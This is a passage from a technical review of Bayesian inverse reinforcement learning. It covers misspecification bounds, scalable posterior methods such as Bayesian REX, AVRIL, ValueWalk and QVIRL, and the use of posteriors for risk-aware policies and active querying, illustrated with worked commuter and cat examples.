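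With unlimited data, the bound follows because the observer's estimate has the smallest divergence of any θ. Because of the curvature, the divergence at a distance x from the estimate is larger by at least (c/2)x². The squared distance from the estimate to the true θ is therefore at most 2/c times the divergence at the true θ. To halve the guaranteed error, the observer has to cut that divergence to a quarter.

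For the commuter who thinks the park is closed, suppose the street's advantage lies between −3 and 3. The curvature of the Boltzmann model in that range is at least 0.045, and the divergence under the true reward is 1.08, so the formula limits the error to 6.9. The actual error is 4, so the bound holds, but it gives the observer no information because two values in the range can differ by at most 6.

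Hong and colleagues also work out what the bound means for particular biases. If the teacher discounts the future by γ* and the observer assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2 · |A| · Rmax · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, this comes to 7.3. A model that gave all four actions equal probability would never have a divergence above 1.4. So the guarantee is linear, as promised, but too weak to be useful even for an error of 0.01.

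Their experiments are more reassuring than these numbers. In three small grids, a simulated teacher could walk to a distant goal worth 3 or a nearer stop worth 1, and 30 percent of moves went in an unintended direction. Some teachers underestimated this risk and others were too short-sighted. When the divergence was small, so was the error in the inferred value of the goal. Results were similar in a video game about landing a spacecraft, including with simulated teachers who were still learning.

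Ten people also played the landing game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings, then mixed this human policy into the observer's model. The error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell as the human policy's share grew. This is encouraging, but the method almost guarantees a small error at the end, when the model and the behaviour are the same. In all these experiments the observer also knew the form of the reward and had to infer only one number.

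### Which errors leave the answer intact

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask which mistakes about the teacher an observer can make and still be guaranteed to infer an acceptable reward. They assume the observer has unlimited data and may consider any reward function. They use two standards for an acceptable reward: the weaker requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

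| Observer assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A perfectly rational teacher | None | None (the ranking is not determined even without errors) |
| The Boltzmann rule | Any, if the teacher takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |

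The Boltzmann rule does well on the weaker standard because the observer gives the highest Q-value to the most frequent action. If a commuter takes the best of three routes on half of all mornings and chooses between the others by the colour of the bus, the observer will misjudge how much she likes each route but will still find the best one. The rule still fails for the commuter who thinks the park is closed, because the route she takes most often isn't the best one for her. It would also fail for someone who gives in to temptation most evenings.

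A wrong β is harmless even on the stricter standard, because it only stretches or shrinks the inferred reward.

An error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities is more serious, because none of the usual models then guarantees the right optimal policies. For example, suppose an observer of the cat that likes the kitchen assumes γ = 0.9 when the true value is 0.89. At 0.9, adding a deposit of 1,000 on the kitchen to a reward doesn't change how well it fits any record, because the cat gives up 900 to enter and gets back 1,000 a step later, which is worth 900 after discounting. But at 0.89 the 1,000 is worth only 890, so a learner that plans with this reward loses 10 for every step it chooses to spend in the kitchen. That loss outweighs the cat's liking for the room, so the learner stays in the bedroom for ever.

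The example needs an enormous deposit, which a prior favouring small or simple rewards would make very improbable. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards can remove such counterexamples. They also say that their theorems require exactly the same optimal policies, and that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give nearly the same policies.

In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate replaced this all-or-nothing test with a distance between rewards. They first removed the deposits and other parts of a reward that never affect the ranking of policies in the given task, then scaled the rest to length 1. Half the distance between two rewards treated this way is 0 if they rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. They reached a less hopeful conclusion, that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors by this measure.

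### Why the bound and the theorems disagree

Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave their assumption of strong log-concavity mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues do give a counterexample, a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when θ is small, stops being best as θ grows, and then becomes best again.

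If the observer allows deposits, log-concavity fails, because changing a deposit doesn't alter the probability of any action. The likelihood is flat in that direction, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. The linear bound therefore applies to an observer who has already reduced the reward to a few numbers that each visibly affect behaviour, while the pessimistic theorems apply to one who has assumed almost nothing about the reward. Demonstrations from a second, clearly different environment can move an observer from the pessimistic case towards the linear one, because they add curvature to the likelihood in directions where it was flat.

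The choice of distance matters too. Suppose the park is really worth 0.01 more to a commuter than the street, and the observer infers that the street is worth 0.01 more. The squared error, which is Hong and colleagues' measure, is a negligible 0.0004. Skalse and Abate's distance is 1, the worst possible, because the observer has inferred the opposite of her preference. The first measure makes more sense for her daily walk, since she would lose almost nothing by taking the street. The second is safer if a learner will use the reward where the same preference has larger consequences.

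### Keeping every reward that fits

An observer who distrusts the choice rule can report the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the behaviour, without using probabilities. Amin and Singh's set is one example, but it assumes that the teacher acts optimally. The observer can relax this assumption by allowing mistakes from any cause, provided that the teacher's average loss of reward stays within a set limit.

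Suppose the observer assumes that the commuter loses an average of at most 1 per morning. She takes the street on 95.3 percent of mornings. If the park were better by x, she would lose 0.953x, so x is at most 1.05. If the street were better by y, she would lose 0.047y, so y is at most about 21. These limits allow the true value, which is that the park is better by 1. In the town where she can see the open gates, she takes the street on 26.9 percent of mornings, and observing her there lowers the limit on y to 1.37.

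The observer keeps the rewards that fit her behavior in both towns, and no longer needs to assume that her mistakes are random or unrelated from one day to the next. Estimating how often she takes each route still requires a representative record. The observer also can't tell from the set of remaining rewards which are more likely or, in this example, which route she prefers. Once the observer knows her habits in both towns, watching her there for longer won't shrink the set. The set also depends on the assumed limit on her loss. An observer who had allowed for a loss of only 0.5 per morning would have excluded her true reward.

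## 2018 to 2026: computing the posterior and acting on it

An observer who accepts the Boltzmann rule and multiplies the probabilities still has to compute the posterior. The likelihood depends on Q*, so the observer must solve a planning problem for every candidate reward to learn how well that reward fits. Even PolicyWalk, with its shortcut, may have to plan thousands of times. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, report that planning for a single candidate reward in an Atari game takes more than ten hours, even on a powerful graphics card. At that rate, 100,000 candidates would take over a century.

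### Comparing recordings instead of planning

Brown and colleagues avoided the planning by using a different kind of evidence. Their method, Bayesian REX, starts from recordings of varying quality and from judgments about which of two recordings is better. The probability that someone with reward R prefers recording τ₂ to recording τ₁ is

P(τ₂ preferred|R) = exp(β · R(τ₂)) / (exp(β · R(τ₁)) + exp(β · R(τ₂)))

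where R(τ) is the total reward along the recording. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the judgments. The action-level rule needs planning because it compares an action with everything the teacher could have done instead. This rule compares two recordings that already exist, so the program only has to add up their rewards.

Adding up the rewards of the frames would still be slow if the program had to run a large neural network on every frame for every candidate reward function. Brown and colleagues first train a network to summarise each frame in 64 numbers, partly by making it predict the player's action, the next frame and the time between two frames. They then freeze the network and treat the reward as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers. For each recording, they add up each number across all frames once, so testing a new set of weights takes only a few multiplications.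 With 66 judgments, a laptop produced 100,000 samples from the posterior in about five minutes.

They tested the method on five games, with 12 recordings of mediocre play for each and the scores hidden from the program. The table gives the average scores of policies trained on the posterior's average reward and on its most probable reward. T-REX is an older method that learns a single reward from the same judgments.

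| Game | Best recording | Average reward | Most probable reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Both policies beat the best recording in every game, but the judgments came from the true scores and so contained no errors. In small grids, where planning is feasible, ordinary Bayesian IRL did significantly better than Bayesian REX when given more than five optimal demonstrations and no ranking. Bayesian REX did better when the demonstrations were imperfect but ranked.

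### One set of Q-values for the whole posterior

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the demonstrations and approximated the posterior instead. They used variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions and adjusts its parameters until it is as close to the posterior as possible. In their method, AVRIL, a neural network gives each reward a normal distribution, q, with its own mean and variance. A second network gives a single set of Q-values. The program trains both by maximising

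Σ [log P(a|s,Q) − KL(q(R)‖P(R)) + λ · log q(Q(s,a) − γ · Q(s′,a′))]

The sum runs over the recorded steps. The first term favours Q-values that predict the teacher's actions, and the second keeps q close to the prior. In the third, Q(s,a) − γ · Q(s′,a′) is the reward the Q-values imply for one step, and λ sets how strongly the program favours Q-values whose implied rewards are probable under q.

AVRIL needs no simulator, so it can learn from hospital records, and it trains in minutes. On intensive care records, it predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics with the highest accuracy of the methods compared. The inferred reward for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell below average. This makes medical sense, but nobody knows the doctors' true rewards, so the inferred reward can't be checked against them.

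Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that one set of Q-values can't reflect a distribution of rewards. Suppose a commuter takes the street and the park equally often, and her choice has no later consequences, so her Q-values equal her rewards. If each reward has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the formula is largest when both Q-values are 0 and both variances in q are 1 − λ. This holds however many mornings the observer sees, because the number of mornings multiplies all three terms equally. The width of the posterior therefore depends on λ, not on the amount of data.

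### Learning the likelihood from other teachers

Sometimes the observer already has demonstrations from tasks with known rewards, such as treatments whose goals the doctors wrote in their notes. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, use these to estimate the likelihood without Q-values or a choice rule. Each known example consists of a state sⱼ, an action aⱼ and a reward function Rⱼ, and the estimate is a weighted average over the examples:

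P(s,a|R) ≈ Σⱼ K(distance from (s,a) to (sⱼ,aⱼ)) · K′(distance from R to Rⱼ) / Σⱼ K′(distance from R to Rⱼ)

K and K′ are kernels, functions that shrink as the distance grows. Suppose the observer has data on 100 mornings from commuters known to want "time" and 100 from commuters known to want "greenery". The first group took the street on 73 mornings and the second on 27. With narrow kernels, the estimated probability of taking the street is 73 percent under "time" and 27 percent under "greenery". With a very wide K′, the data from the two groups blend and both estimates approach 50 percent.

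The method then multiplies the estimates for the new teacher's demonstrations. But each factor is the joint probability of the state and action, whereas the usual product includes only the action's probability given the state. Multiplying them treats the states as independent draws, so a patient who stays in the same condition for ten days counts as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Mandyam and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on the rewards that predict the true behaviour, provided that both sets of data grow without limit and the known rewards cover all the possibilities. The theorem includes no rate of convergence. Kernels work poorly with many unknowns. For example, in a 5-by-5 grid with a separate reward for each square, the posterior average was wrong in some squares. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, Mandyam and colleagues reduced 46 measurements to three features.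 With fewer than 1,000 demonstrated steps, policies based on their posterior lost about as much reward as AVRIL's or less.

### From Q-values back to rewards

Computing Q-values from rewards requires planning, but the reverse takes one step. Rearranging the equation for Q* gives the inverse Bellman equation:

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ · Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) · max_b Q*(s′,b)

Suppose the cat in the three-room flat has a Q-value of 9 for going from the hall to the kitchen and 10 for staying in the kitchen, with γ = 0.9. The reward is then 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 in the hall and 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 in the kitchen.

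ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues published in 2024, uses this equation to sample the posterior. At each step it proposes a set of Q-values, computes the likelihood directly from them, and then computes the corresponding rewards and their prior probability. A correction factor accounts for the change of variables from rewards to Q-values. The calculation is also easy to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use the slope of the posterior to propose long jumps that it will probably accept.

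The table gives the seconds per effective sample, which is a sample that carries as much information as an independent draw. The middle row shows PolicyWalk with the same slope-following sampler.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with slopes | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the smallest grid, PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced matching posteriors. AVRIL's posterior was much narrower for some squares and assigned extremely low probability to the true rewards of the goal and the obstacle. But ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours on three standard control problems, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

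Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, combines the inverse equation with variational inference. A neural network outputs a joint normal distribution over the Q-values, including their correlations, which matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the teacher's behaviour unchanged. The largest of several normally distributed values isn't itself normally distributed, so the program replaces its distribution with a normal one of approximately the same mean and variance. This makes the rewards normally distributed too.

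The paper assumes that "conditional on the optimal Q-values, the actions chosen by the expert are independent". It also fixes β, so the likelihood does not account for habit or for variation in how carefully the teacher chooses. But QVIRL's training formula averages each action's probability over the uncertain Q-values before multiplying, as if the teacher drew new Q-values for every action. This can make the posterior too wide. For the commuter who takes the street and the park equally often, the prior already gives each route an average probability of one half. No other distribution fits her record better under this formula, so it would return the prior even after 2,000 mornings. With β = 1, the correct posterior would by then give a 95 percent probability that the two rewards differ by less than about 0.09.

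Bajgar and colleagues tested the methods on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. A 90 percent interval should contain a square's true reward about 90 percent of the time. The intervals contained it 90.1 percent of the time for QVIRL, 88.8 percent for ValueWalk and 52.1 percent for AVRIL, even though the researchers had tuned λ in AVRIL's favour. The simulated teachers followed the Boltzmann rule, so the test checked the computation of the posterior but not the model of the teacher. With at most 25 steps on 64 squares, the test was also unlikely to reveal a posterior that fails to narrow when choices recur.

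QVIRL can also learn from the raw pixels of Atari games. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that doesn't compute a posterior. Bajgar and colleagues describe QVIRL as the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels. Bayesian REX also starts from images, but it needs judgments about which recordings are better, and it freezes its image network before computing the posterior.

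### Limits on the learner's loss

A hospital that wants a robot to lift patients needs to know how badly the robot might do. Brown and Niekum estimate this from samples of the posterior. For each sampled reward, they compute how much less of it the robot's policy would collect than the best policy would. They then report a high percentile of these losses, such as the 95th. This compares the robot with the best policy for the teacher's reward, which may be better than the teacher's own policy.

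To allow for sampling error, the method uses a loss slightly further up the sorted list. With 1,000 samples, it uses the 961st loss instead of the 950th to give 95 percent confidence. This calculation treats the samples as independent, although neighbouring samples in a random walk resemble each other.

In 200 random grids, with the absolute values of the reward weights scaled to sum to 1, the average limit on the loss after a single demonstration was 0.94. The limits were correct in 98 percent of trials. An older guarantee based on matching features gave a limit of 143, and lowering it to 0.94 would have taken 23,146 demonstrations. In a driving simulation, Brown and Niekum compared a safe policy that kept to the right with one that ignored other cars and one that tried to hit them. Their limits ranked the three policies correctly after one safe demonstration. A worst-case limit based on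 features ranked the safe policy last, because the demonstrator had used all the lanes.

If the posterior is too narrow, the limit on the loss is too low. Suppose a learner always takes the street for the commuter, which would lose 1 per morning if she wants "greenery". After five street mornings, the ordinary product gives "greenery" a probability of 0.7 percent, so the 95th percentile of the loss is zero. Allowing a 10 percent chance that she acts from habit raises the probability of "greenery" to 9.7 percent and the 95th percentile to 1.

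Brown and colleagues used Bayesian REX to evaluate policies in the same way. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing kept the game running for almost 100,000 steps and scored zero. It had the highest average predicted reward (102.5, against 57.6 for the best policy that actually played), but the 5th percentile of its predicted reward was −1,557. A posterior too narrow to include the reward functions that penalised this policy would have ranked it first.

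The low percentile can also make a good policy look worse than a bad one. In Breakout, the best policy scored 401 but had a 5th percentile of −370, while the policy that did nothing had a 5th percentile of 1.0. No recording had scored above 32, so the recordings didn't rule out that hitting the upper bricks was bad. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked recording of each policy, the 5th percentile rose to 289 for the best policy and fell to −13.5 for the one that did nothing.

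### Cautious policies

A learner can also use the posterior to choose a cautious policy by maximising the average over the worst tenth of outcomes. The policy in Ramachandran and Amir's theorem instead maximises the average over all plausible rewards.

Suppose the cat's owner has opened the detour to the kitchen, and the learner thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the hall is worth −2 to the cat and otherwise 0. The hall route is worth either 6.3 or 8.1, averaging 7.83, and the detour is always worth 7.29. A learner that maximises the average goes through the hall. A cautious learner that maximises the average over the worst tenth of cases takes the detour, because the hall route is worth only 6.3 in those cases. But if an overly narrow posterior reduces the 15 percent to 1 percent, the hall route averages 7.92 over the worst tenth, and the cautious learner also goes through the hall.

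Bajgar and colleagues compared both kinds of policy on their random grids. Random behaviour scores 0, and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. The last two columns use ValueWalk's posterior as the standard.

| Posterior and policy | True reward | Average over posterior | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
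| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With QVIRL, caution lowered the average score by 16.8 points and raised the score in the worst tenth by only 0.7, well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that QVIRL represents extreme rewards less accurately than average ones. A posterior can therefore have reliable 90 percent intervals and still be a poor guide to rare disasters.

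### Asking for the next demonstration

Someone who shows a robot how to set a table by putting a vase in the middle may mean that the vase belongs in the middle, anywhere on the table or next to a cup. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) let the robot ask for help where its mistakes might do the most harm. Their program, ActiveVaR, computes a high percentile of the loss for each state and asks the teacher what to do in the state where it is highest. It then updates the posterior and repeats until the percentile is below a chosen threshold in every state.

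With an older method, the robot asks about the states where the teacher's action is most uncertain, even if the answer would make no difference. In one grid, the robot had to cross a blue square from every starting point on the right. The older method kept choosing questions about that area, while ActiveVaR moved on to a yellow square that the robot could avoid. ActiveVaR also reduced the loss faster in grids with 48 features. When the teacher criticised the robot's own attempts instead, a method that calculates the expected information from each question did better per question, but it took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

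QVIRL makes it possible to ask such questions in larger tasks. In the 8-by-8 grids, its questions were almost as useful as ValueWalk's over 30 rounds, while learning with AVRIL stalled after about ten. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that AVRIL's uncertainty changes too little after new answers.

A posterior that is too narrow makes ActiveVaR stop too soon. With a threshold of 0.5, it would stop after the commuter's five street mornings, because the 95th percentile of the loss is already zero. An observer who allows for a habit would keep asking. But if the questions are always about the same two routes and she answers from habit, a program that multiplies the likelihoods of her answers will eventually stop, even though those answers add no new information.

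### Independence beyond demonstrations

Bayesian REX assumes that judgments are independent given the reward. In its Atari tests, the 66 judgments cover every possible pair of 12 recordings. If these judgments were derived from a single ranking of the recordings, they can't be independent, because ranking A above B and B above C also puts A above C.

If all 12 recordings are equally good under some reward and the ranking is random, each possible ranking has a probability of 1 in 479 million. Multiplying the probabilities of the 66 pairwise comparisons, each one half, gives about 1 in 7 × 10¹⁹, which makes the evidence against this reward about 150 billion times too strong. Applying Luce's rule to the choice of the best of the 12, then the best of the remaining 11, and so on, would give the ranking its correct probability.

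Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (Implicit) Choice*, extended the Boltzmann rule to many kinds of feedback. They treat a demonstration, a comparison, a push on a robot's arm or a press of the off switch as a choice from a set of options. Each option stands for one or more trajectories, and the person picks it with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected reward). They combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying the likelihoods, which assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward and the options. If a person wrongly believes that a vase is fragile, she may push the robot away from it and also prefer the recording in which the robot keeps its distance, so the product counts her false belief twice. Jeon and colleagues also point out that a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give can carry information about the reward.

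Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study a learner who sees questions, each with one of possibly many correct answers. They assume that the questions are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and that the demonstrator answers each by a fixed policy that gives only correct answers. The question-and-answer pairs are therefore independent given the policy. The policy need not follow the Boltzmann rule or choose among correct answers in any particular way, so the demonstrator could always prefer short answers. Joshi and colleagues show that maximising the likelihood can fail in this setting, and give another method for which the number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules for what counts as correct. The guarantee would not cover cases where one question leads to the next, such as successive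 turns of a conversation.
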